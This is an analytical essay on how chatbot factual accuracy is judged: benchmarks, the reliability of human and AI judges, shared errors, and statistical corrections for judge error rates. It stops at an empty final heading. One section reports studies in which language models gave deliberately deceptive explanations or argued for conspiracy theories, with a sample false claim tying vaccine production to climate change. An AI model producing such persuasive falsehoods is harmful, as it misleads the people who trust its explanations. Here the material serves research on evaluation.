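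The default also determines whether a short time limit can make the text look more or less accurate than it is. A hurried judge misses evidence, which lowers the score when claims need support and raises it when only contradictions count. NewsBench's paper gives no time per claim, so it is hard to tell how many "true" verdicts mean that an expert found good evidence and how many mean the expert found nothing.

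It would be better to keep three labels (supported, contradicted and undecided) and publish the count for each. Readers could then calculate the false-claim rate with undecided claims counted as either true or false.

### NewsBench's verdicts on four chatbots

In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues put 3,135 prompts to four chatbots. About half the prompts came from places where people discuss politics online, and experts or AI models wrote the rest. The chatbots could search the web and were all told to answer accurately and concisely and to say when they were uncertain. Their responses contained roughly 190,000 checkable claims, far too many for experts to check, so an AI judge built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts.

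| Model | Claims per response | False-claim rate | Responses with a false claim | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50% |

The last column applies the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ to the averages in the second and third columns. Both measures here include every false claim, unlike OpenAI's 2025 figures, so severity can't explain the gap between the last two columns. The gap is fairly small, which suggests that errors clustered only moderately, and part of it reflects differences in length between responses. Grok had a lower false-claim rate than Claude but a slightly higher share of responses with a false claim. Grok's longer responses only partly explain this, because the formula accounts for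 average length and still predicts a higher share for Claude. Claude's errors were probably concentrated in fewer responses.

Some of the errors were clear contradictions. forumai, the company's newsletter, reports that Gemini gave the 2026 increase in Arkansas health insurance premiums as 65–67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier, but NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Other cases again depended on how strictly the claim was judged. Grok wrote that, according to US assessments, Iran had no effective navy, air force or advanced air defences left, but public reports described these forces as degraded.

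The table's reliability depends on the AI judge. The newsletter advertises 86% agreement between its judges and experts, but in the paper that figure appears to match the test of political neutrality. On factuality, the AI judge matched the experts' final labels on 74% of the test claims. If 20% of the claims were false, a judge that accepted every claim would have matched about 80% of the labels without catching any false claims. The published averages imply that the AI judge caught about three quarters of the false claims but also rejected about a quarter of the true ones.

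A Tier 1 fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One response, for example, stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the AI judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, including those on claims that experts had also marked false.

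That conclusion is more generous than NewsBench's rule, which counts ambiguous claims as true. An AI judge that calls an ambiguous claim false has misapplied the rule, even if its reasons are defensible, and the 60% doesn't separate these cases from the experts' real mistakes. The review also left out claims that the AI judge had passed and the experts had rejected, which could have shown whether the judge was too lenient. Still, the missile example shows that the experts' labels contain errors too, which limits what any score based on them can show.

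The test results are also hard to reconcile with the table. If the AI judge had rejected a quarter of all true claims in the main run, every chatbot would have had a false-claim rate of at least about 25%, but the highest is 4.30%. The test claims may have been much harder than typical ones, or the judge may have worked differently in the main run. Either way, we can't use the test to estimate how many of the claims marked false in the table are really false.

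The ranking should also be treated with some caution, because GPT-5.5 was part of the judge and also wrote the top-ranked responses. If the responses and the judge's assessment contained the same error or relied on the same poor source, the judge would have been less likely to flag the problem. ChatGPT's lead is large and may well be real, but a judge from another company would have made it more convincing. Forum AI also has an interest in showing that its method works, since evaluations are its business, but it publishes the unflattering alpha of 0.39, which makes the rest of the paper easier to trust.

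### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact's 2026 benchmark compares chatbots' daily answers to 22 questions with the fact-checkers' own answers. People reach the verdicts, so the benchmark covers far fewer questions than NewsBench. Some questions were simple, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity promises the same editorial standards that it applies to claims by public figures.

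Staff scored answers on five criteria. Factuality means that the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Transparency means citing sources and admitting uncertainty, and timeliness means that the information is current. Consistency means giving materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings. Civic responsibility includes balance on democratically important questions and not amplifying misinformation. Only factuality is accuracy in the narrow sense, although an outdated answer will often fail on both factuality and timeliness.

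Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main misinformation surrounding the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Judges can easily miss the second kind of error when they check claims one at a time. A statement about who qualifies for a service may be true in England but false in Scotland, so the verdict depends on whether the judge assumes it refers only to England. The omission is obvious when judges compare the statement with a benchmark answer that lists the differences.

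Asking the same questions every day shows whether a chatbot stays accurate from one day to the next, which a single round can't show, but it doesn't add topics to the sample. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions come to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but a chatbot that gets one policy wrong may repeat the mistake 70 times. The results therefore measure accuracy on these 22 questions quite precisely, but are much less informative about the thousands of others that people might ask. Answers can also change for good reasons, so the fact-checkers have to update their own whenever a policy changes.

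The benchmark included no scores for human-written answers, so it can't show whether a fact-checker answering the same 22 questions under the same conditions would have done better than the chatbots. Full Fact could test this by asking staff who hadn't seen the benchmark answers to write their own, then mixing these with the chatbots' answers before scoring.

### One fact-checker and 128 claims

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an influential study of persuasion, used a much simpler check. The researchers recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo argued with most of them about it over three rounds of messages, and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest. Arguing with the model reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. To see whether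 the model had persuaded people with falsehoods, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in example conversations about 11 kinds of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them.

That is good evidence that the chatbot didn't rely on blatant falsehoods, but much weaker evidence that its accuracy was exactly 99.2%. Even if the 128 claims had been a random sample, finding no false ones would be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 3%. The real uncertainty is larger because the researchers chose the conversations as representative examples, and claims from the same conversation aren't independent. With only one fact-checker, agreement can't be measured. The paper also doesn't describe the fact-checker's instructions, the permitted evidence or the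 default verdict for unproven claims. A fact-checker who marked every claim "true" unless something contradicted it would find few errors.

The subject may also have helped the chatbot. So much has been published about assassinations, the moon landings and the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a model can refute the usual conspiracy theories with facts that have been repeated many times. It would be far more surprising if the chatbot were as accurate about last week's news.

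A later study by an overlapping team found more errors. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. An AI judge with web access rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false. When GPT-4o argued against the theories, its claims averaged 87.0, and 4.5% were false. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate arguments, the average rose to 89.9 and the false share fell to 4.0%.

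The model, the judge, the scale and the choice of claims all changed between 2024 and 2026, so the rise from no false claims to 4.5% doesn't show that chatbots became less accurate. The prompts in the later study also allowed the model to lie until the researchers added the accuracy instruction. The cut-off at 40 is itself a default rule, since a claim that scores 45 isn't labelled "false" even though the judge considered it closer to inaccurate than accurate. A fair comparison would have the 2024 fact-checker and the AI judge rate the same claims.

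*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cites a check of this sort for a similar AI judge. Two professional fact-checkers rated the accuracy of a sample of messages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the AI judge's. The judge and the fact-checkers therefore largely agreed on which messages were more accurate, but they may still have disagreed on how accurate the messages were. The correlation would have been the same if the judge had rated every message 20 points lower than it did.

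## How accurate human judges are and what misleads them

A false-claim rate depends on the verdicts used to calculate it, and human checkers make many mistakes. In the test by Jain and colleagues, which used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024, individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, their majority verdict 80.6%, and the AI judge 87.7%.

The workers came from a general online pool and could search the web. They gave about 10,200 verdicts in roughly 800 paid hours, or less than five minutes per verdict, including a short tutorial and quiz. The researchers had trained the AI judge on worked examples by specially instructed raters, and its verdict on each sentence was a majority vote over an average of 33 runs. Comparing it with the human majority is therefore probably fairer than comparing it with a single worker.

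The scoring also slightly favoured the AI judge, which always answered "accurate" or "inaccurate", the only two reference labels. Workers could also choose "unsupported" or "disputed", and the researchers counted both as "inaccurate". If a worker found nothing about phosphorus feeding algae and answered "unsupported", that counted as an error because the sentence is true. "Can't confidently assess" always counted as an error, so workers who admitted they couldn't tell scored worse on average than workers who guessed at random.

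The instructions defined a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, which made the "unsupported" label harder to use. A claim with no evidence either way passes under that definition, but a worker who picks the label that seems to fit best would fail it as "unsupported". Some of the 24.9% error rate may therefore reflect confusion about how to label such claims rather than ignorance of the facts.

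Practice seems to help. Individual accuracy rose to 82.7% in a later round, when many workers had already done this task or similar ones. Bonuses helped less. Jain and colleagues offered some workers double pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. On the sentences that the AI judge was least sure about, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, so carelessness is probably not the main problem.

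Other groups have done no better. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, four groups with different levels of education scored between 58% and 73% without help. Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, since they depend on how hard the claims are. Professionals also disagree with each other about verdicts. Agreement among the experts recruited by Wilde and colleagues was low, with an alpha of 0.39.

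### Where people still beat the AI judge

Jain and colleagues measured the AI judge's confidence by the share of its runs that agreed with its final verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI judge was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. When the human majority decided these sentences and the AI judge decided the other 1,638, overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI judge alone.

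People's accuracy also fell on these sentences, but by less than the AI judge's. The published averages imply that the AI judge was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and the human majority on about 82%.

Combined accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people deciding the uncertain sentences could also see search results and quotations that the AI judge had collected. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the researchers opened that round to people who had taken part before. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes both combined figures slightly too high. Even so, the results suggest that scarce human time for scoring explanations is well spent on the claims where an AI judge's runs disagree.

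### Why a majority vote helped so little

If five judges are each right 75.1% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are. The probability of this is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.751^{k}\,0.249^{5-k}\approx 0.90$$

The crowd workers gave an average of 5.3 verdicts per sentence, so their majority vote should have been right about 90% of the time instead of 80.6%. The most likely reason for most of the shortfall is that people tend to get the same sentences wrong.

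Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the sentences are so misleading that each judge is right only 30% of the time, and that each judge is right 86% of the time on the rest. Individual accuracy is then about 75%, as in the study. A majority vote of five judges is right on 98% of the easier sentences but only 16% of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 81.5%. Voting lowers accuracy on the misleading sentences because the few judges who get the answer right are usually outvoted.

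The later round supports this explanation. Workers judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, but only 74.1% of the 280 that the AI judge had trouble with. Some sentences are evidently harder for nearly everyone, and this alone makes judges' errors correlated.

Ties also played a part, because Jain and colleagues labelled a sentence "inaccurate" when the vote was tied, which is always wrong for a true sentence. With four independent judges who were each right 75.1% of the time, the vote would be tied on 21% of sentences, and a true sentence would get the right label only 74% of the time. The number of votes varied from sentence to sentence, so this rule could explain a good part of the shortfall. The paper's appendix also gives the first round's majority accuracy as 84.7%, not 80.6%, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Shared errors fit the data well, but the data don't show exactly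 how large their effect is.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect invented citations, provides a clearer example of shared error, although the judges were three AI models rather than people. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of 80 fabricated citations but on only 32.7% of 52 real papers that an earlier version of the test had wrongly labelled as fabricated. Relying on that vote would have repeated most of the labelling errors that the researchers had corrected. The scoring counted "uncertain" as "fabricated", which would have pushed all three models' results towards "fabricated".

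Shared errors also weaken adjudication. If two fact-checkers each err on 10% of claims, but all their errors fall on the same difficult fifth, each is wrong on half of that fifth. Even if they decide separately, both will be wrong on 5% of all claims, compared with 1% if their errors were fully independent. The claims they both get wrong never reach the referee, because the two fact-checkers agree on them. Recruiting judges with different training, or having them use different sources, may therefore improve accuracy more than adding another judge of the same kind.

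### Judges who read a convincing explanation

A person judging an explanation has usually just read an argument for its claims. That argument helps the judge understand what the claims mean, but it may also persuade the judge that they are true.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect by giving 80 crowd workers 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. Workers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw ten passages from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time and took about two and a half minutes per claim. Those who instead saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false were right 74% of the time and took one minute per claim.

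Workers' accuracy depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right. Those who saw a correct explanation reached the right verdict 87% of the time. Those who saw a wrong one did so only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for workers who judged the same claims without help. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time, so workers would have been slightly more accurate if they had always copied its verdict.

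Si and colleagues then showed other workers two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. One false claim was that Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third all-time among Major League Baseball managers. ChatGPT's explanation for the claim cited Wikipedia and repeated that he ranked third, while its explanation against correctly put him fifth. Both read well, and some workers believed the wrong one. Even workers who saw the Wikipedia passages together with a single explanation were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

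*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people to judge a model's answers, half of them wrong, to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
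| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Explanations for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, an explanation in favour of an answer raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4, and the full reasoning didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers at all. These results are slightly more favourable than their conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning persuade people without informing them. Explanations both for and against an answer appear to work best, but each group had only 25 people and each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. People accepted around half of the wrong answers whatever they saw, which is probably the most worrying result.

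Jain and colleagues varied which parts of the AI judge's output workers saw for the 280 uncertain sentences. Without help, workers in this round were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI judge had got right and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Seeing its search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 79.3% on the sentences it had got right, but left it about the same (64.0%) on those it had got wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy on the former to 86% but made workers significantly worse on the latter. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score did the same. With the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy on sentences the AI judge had got wrong was too small to distinguish from chance.

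Overall, only the search results with quotations clearly improved accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy was 64.9% when workers saw two opposing outputs side by side, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it. The quotations no longer helped the more practised workers in the later round, and seeing the full output with a confidence score reduced their accuracy on these sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

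It seems safest to give judges evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. All four groups in *CANDY* became more accurate with a model's assistance, so help from AI isn't always harmful. But judges who all consult the same assistant will tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote will not remove.

### When the explanation is meant to deceive

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that deliberately argued for the wrong answer. The 589 participants rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For false news headlines, the verdict "this is true" alone raised belief by an estimated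 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. Wrong feedback also reduced belief in true headlines, and reduced it more when it included an explanation.

Explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. This flaw lowered belief by 0.35 points, about as much as an explanation had added. People therefore noticed some bad arguments, but that doesn't show they would notice a false premise. Danry and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that blames the climate crisis on vaccine production and names two processes, freeze-drying and chromatography. Manufacturers use both, but there is no evidence that either causes significant emissions. A judge who looked up the terms would find that they are real and might trust the rest.

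People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Scores on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind made no significant difference. The first finding is a reason to test judges on claims with known answers instead of asking them how much they know.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This may partly be an effect of the scale, because an honest explanation can raise a true headline's rating of 4 by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. The participants were reporting beliefs, not researching claims for a verdict, and the researchers had selected the best explanations. The results show what can sway a reader, but a fact-checker who looks for independent evidence should be harder to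 mislead.

### Errors that favour one author

A study can fairly compare a model's explanations with a person's even if its judges are quite inaccurate, as long as they misjudge both equally often. The comparison fails when judges miss more errors in one author's text or reject more of that author's true claims.

A judge's accuracy can be described by sensitivity, the share of false claims that the judge marks false, and specificity, the share of true claims that the judge marks true. In an invented example, 10% of a model's claims and 5% of a human author's claims are false. Specificity is 90% for both, so judges wrongly mark a tenth of the true claims from each as false.

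| | Model | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Marked false, with sensitivity of 70% for both | 16% | 13% | 3 points |
| Marked false, with sensitivity of 40% for the model and 70% for the human | 13% | 13% | none |

In the second row, the judges' errors make both authors look less accurate than they are and shrink the difference between them, but the human still scores higher. The more accurate author will still score higher whenever sensitivity and specificity are the same for both authors and add up to more than 100%. In the third row, judges overlook more of the model's errors, and the two authors appear equally accurate. If sensitivity for the model fell to 30%, the model would appear more accurate than the human, and checking more claims would only make that wrong result look more certain.

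Confident wording can lead human judges to miss factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, secretly instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously. They asked crowd workers to look for factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google where necessary, and checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The workers missed errors overall, but missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, yet the workers reported more. The researchers' labels aren't a perfect standard, especially since they knew what they were testing, but chance differences in the texts can't easily explain the pattern.

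Other faults also affected the workers' verdicts on facts. The workers were more likely to call an answer factually incorrect when Hosking and colleagues showed it next to the wrong question, although its facts hadn't changed. A fact-checker who writes "probably" where a chatbot writes "clearly" may therefore be rated less accurate for being careful. Hiding the authors' names doesn't solve this, because judges can still see the tone. Rewriting all claims in the same neutral style would help, as long as it kept any hedge that affects whether a claim is true.

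In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues found that the choice of judges can also matter. Nine experts and eleven lay people rated explanations of a computer system's predictions, such as a high risk of diabetes. An OpenAI model wrote one version of the explanations, and the other came from fixed-wording templates. On a five-point scale for factual correctness, experts gave the model 3.82 and the templates 4.54. Lay people gave the model 3.79 and the templates 3.59, but this smaller difference could be chance (p = 0.42).

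Both groups gave the model practically the same score but differed over the templates, which suggests that the model's fluent prose did not mislead the lay people. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that the templates were sometimes technical and less polished, so the lay people may have marked accurate text down for being clumsy. That would still favor the model in this comparison, just as overrating its prose would.

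The experts were most critical of explanations based on a chart of how much each factor had influenced the prediction. They rated the model's explanations 2.35 and the templates 4.55. The model had sometimes misread which direction the bars stood for, an error that sounds plausible unless the reader checks the chart. Still, the study is weak evidence about experts in general, because the raters barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for factual correctness was 0.02 among the experts and 0.04 among the lay people, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three people in each group who agreed most.

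The evidence judges are allowed to use can also favour one type of author. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking a summary only against its source document puts human writers at a disadvantage. People more often add true background from elsewhere, whereas models' additions are more often invented, and this rule counts both as errors. For science news, human summaries scored below the average of five models when checked only against the source, but recovered when the checks also used outside knowledge. These checks were automated, so an unfair rule can bias results even when the judge can't get tired or be charmed by the writing.

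Judges who use an AI assistant may introduce another bias of this kind. If the assistant is the model that wrote the text, it may repeat a false claim and give a persuasive reason for it, and the judges will then miss errors they would have caught in a human's text. Researchers can correct a score for judges' mistakes if they know how common these are, but to compare AI and human writers, they need to measure the judges' sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

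## Estimating judges' error rates and correcting the score

Suppose that 4% of a model's claims and 2% of human writers' claims are false. In both sets, judges mark 75% of the false claims false (their sensitivity) and 95% of the true claims true (their specificity). Out of 1,000 claims by the model, judges catch 30 of the 40 false ones and wrongly flag 48 of the 960 true ones, so they mark 7.8% of the claims false. Out of 1,000 claims by people, they catch 15 of the 20 false ones and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 true ones, so they mark 6.4% false. The model's actual error rate is twice the human rate, but its measured rate is only about 1.2 times as high, and most of the claims marked false in each set are true.

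### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows the judges' error rates can undo this. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for medical screening tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. Let $p$ be the true false-claim rate, $r$ the share of claims that judges mark false, $s$ their sensitivity and $c$ their specificity. Judges flag some false claims correctly and some true claims wrongly, so

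$$r = sp + (1-c)(1-p) = (s+c-1)\,p + (1-c)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$p = \frac{r+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

In the example, the judges would flag 5% of the claims even if every claim were true. Subtracting this 5% from the observed rates and dividing by 0.75 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.70 corrects 7.8% to 4% and 6.4% to 2%. The 5% cancels when we subtract one author's observed rate from the other's, so the observed gap is 0.70 times the true gap, or 1.4 points instead of 2.

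If $s+c=1$, judges flag true and false claims equally often, so the observed rate is the same whatever the true rate is. The true rate can't be recovered in that case, and the formula would divide by zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that imperfect judges estimate a rate correctly only when the true rate has one particular value. For the judges in the example, that value is a false-claim rate of one in six. They overstate lower rates and understate higher ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism, using an AI judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed raw rates of around 20% by less than a percentage point, but for a rarer event with a raw rate of 5%, the formula gives a corrected rate of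 about 2%.

Because false claims are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. The table shows how the result changes in the main example if researchers misjudge specificity by two percentage points, with sensitivity still at 75%.

| | Model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
| Claims marked false | 7.8% | 6.4% | 1.4 points |
| Corrected with a specificity of 95% (the true value) | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
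| Corrected with a specificity of 97% | 6.7% | 4.7% | 1.9 points |
| Corrected with a specificity of 93% | 1.2% | −0.9% | 2.1 points |

If the estimate of specificity is off by two points, the gap between the two authors' corrected error rates hardly changes, because the same mistake affects both, but the separate rates and their ratio become useless. An error of that size is common when the estimate comes from only 100 true claims.

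*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a medical example with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive (5.3%), and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The specificity came from another study, in which the test was right for 31 of 32 uninfected people. If it had been right for all 32, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and if it had been right for 30, the figure would have been −1.0%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity on one data set was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

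A negative rate can also mean that the judge's error rates don't apply to the text being scored. For instance, correcting ChatGPT's false-claim rate in NewsBench (0.85%) with the AI judge's sensitivity and specificity on the test claims (about 75% each) gives −48%. Rounding such a result up to zero and reporting it would be a mistake.

The correction can't help when judges flag nothing, because with $r=0$ the formula gives zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an AI judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

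### Judges who treat the two authors differently

The ranking can reverse if judges miss a larger share of the model's false claims than of the human authors'. In the main example, with specificity still at 95%, judges mark a fraction $0.04s + 0.048$ of the model's claims false, where $s$ is their sensitivity for the model. When $s$ is below 40%, this fraction is less than the 6.4% of the human authors' claims that they mark false.

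A far smaller difference in specificity has the same effect. With sensitivity back at 75% for both, the model and the human writers look equally accurate if judges pass about 96.5% of the model's true claims and 95% of the humans'. The model's text contains 24 true claims for every false one, so a small change in the share of true claims passed shifts its score as much as a large change in the share of errors caught. Confident wording might well produce a difference of this size, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers reported more errors in cautious texts than in confident ones, although the cautious texts contained fewer.

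Correcting both scores with the same error rates makes the comparison worse if judges miss more of the model's errors than people's. Suppose judges' sensitivity is 75% for people's claims but only 30% for the model's. If judges mark 6.0% of the model's claims false and 6.4% of people's, the model seems more accurate by 0.4 points. Correcting both scores with a sensitivity of 75% gives 1.4% for the model and 2.0% for people, which increases the model's false lead to 0.6 points.

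*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with AI judges. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models widened this apparent gap to between 22 and 33 points, depending on the judge. With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was no longer confidently wrong, but it was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −64 to +53 points for one judge.

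Finding no significant difference in the judges' error rates between two models doesn't make it safe to correct both models' scores with the same rates. On mathematics questions, the judges' overall quality did not differ significantly between the two models, but the shared correction turned Gemma's 0.3-point lead into a deficit of 6 to 9 points. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the judges' sensitivity and specificity for each model, with their uncertainty.

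### Planted claims and second checks

One way to estimate judges' error rates is to plant claims with known answers among the real ones. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with PhD students who checked long AI-written research reports in their own specialities. The researchers created false claims by altering real sentences to contain errors that models had been seen to make, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. This took little work, because they only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error. For true claims, they chose narrow statements and checked them against the cited source.

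Of the 143 planted claims in the test set, 120 were false. The experts judged only 60.8% of the claims correctly, while somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts' overall score can't be used in the Rogan-Gladen formula, but it does put bounds on their sensitivity. They gave 87 correct verdicts, at most 23 of them on true claims, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the false ones, or 53% to 73%.

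Error rates measured on planted claims are misleading if those claims are easier or harder to judge than natural ones. An altered sentence may clash with the text around it and so be easier to catch. Narrow claims with a clear source are probably easier to pass than typical true claims, which would make specificity look too high. The experts also knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests, so they may have been more careful than judges usually are.

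The correction's precision also depends on the mix of true and false claims checked. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot and using its results to divide the remaining checks between the two. For the model in the main example, the correction is most precise with about twelve true claims for every false one, nearly the reverse of *DeepFact*'s mix. Comparing two authors takes more checks. About 30 false claims from each would usually be enough to tell a sensitivity of 75% from one of 40%, but telling a specificity of 95% from one of 96.5% would take nearly 3,000 true claims from each, which is more than all but a few studies could check.

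Researchers can instead recheck a sample of the judges' real verdicts, with more time and better evidence. The sample has to include claims that the judges passed. Of the 1,000 model claims in the example, the judges flagged 78, and rechecking all of them would show that 48 were true. But the ten false claims the judges missed are among the 922 they passed. Rechecking 100 of those 922 would find about one false claim on average, and none about a third of the time. Rechecking is therefore a good way to measure specificity, but measuring sensitivity takes less work with planted errors.

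Checking only the disagreements saves work but biases the result. When Huang and colleagues tested their AI judge on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human reference labels, it matched 84.6% of the labels. They re-examined the 29 mismatches, decided that many of the labels were wrong, and raised their estimate of the judge's accuracy to 94.7%. They did not re-examine the 159 matches, where the judge and the label could both have been wrong, so the estimate could only rise.

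Ideally, the second checker should not see the first verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the AI judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it. But seeing an AI system's verdict can also make experts more accurate. In *DeepFact*, experts reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three increasingly capable AI systems, and the experts' accuracy on the planted claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Reviewing the first system's output led them to correct 32 wrong verdicts and abandon only four right ones. On another 16 claims, the experts and the system were both wrong, and the experts corrected none of these errors. Labels made this way may be the best available, but they are a poor basis for measuring the errors of the AI systems that helped make them.

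### What repetition and agreement reveal

Having judges check the same claims twice gives a minimum error rate without needing known answers. About a month after the main work, *DeepFact*'s experts judged their unplanted claims again and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. On a true-or-false question, a judge who gives two different verdicts must be wrong once. If we treat the experts' verdicts as true-or-false, the 7.3% that changed imply an error rate of at least 3.65%, averaged over the two occasions. The actual rate could be much higher, because a judge who misunderstands a technical term will probably still misunderstand it a month later. The experts could also see the AI systems' verdicts the second time, which may have made them more consistent.

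Two judges who disagree on 10% of claims must have an average error rate of at least 5%. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) describes a more general lower bound on annotators' error that also doesn't require knowing the truth.

An actual estimate, as opposed to a bound, requires an assumption about how the errors are related. If two judges are each right with probability $q$ and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

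$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 90% then implies an accuracy of about 94.7%. An accuracy of 5.3% would fit just as well, so we also have to assume that judges are right more often than wrong. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, gives a version for any number of labels and shows that it requires independent verdicts, equally good judges, and claims of equal difficulty.

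When two judges make the same errors, their accuracy is lower than their agreement rate would imply if their errors were independent. If they agree on 90% of claims, their average accuracy is 95% minus the share of claims on which both are wrong. With independent errors, that share is only 0.3%, so average accuracy is 94.7%. If both are wrong on 5% of claims, it falls to 90%, and if both are wrong on 15%, it falls to 80%.

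Even where the independence assumption holds, overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter. Two independent judges with the error rates in the main example would agree on 89.4% of the model's claims. From this, the formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 94.4%, very close to the true 94.2%, but that estimate doesn't show that each judge misses a quarter of the false claims.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

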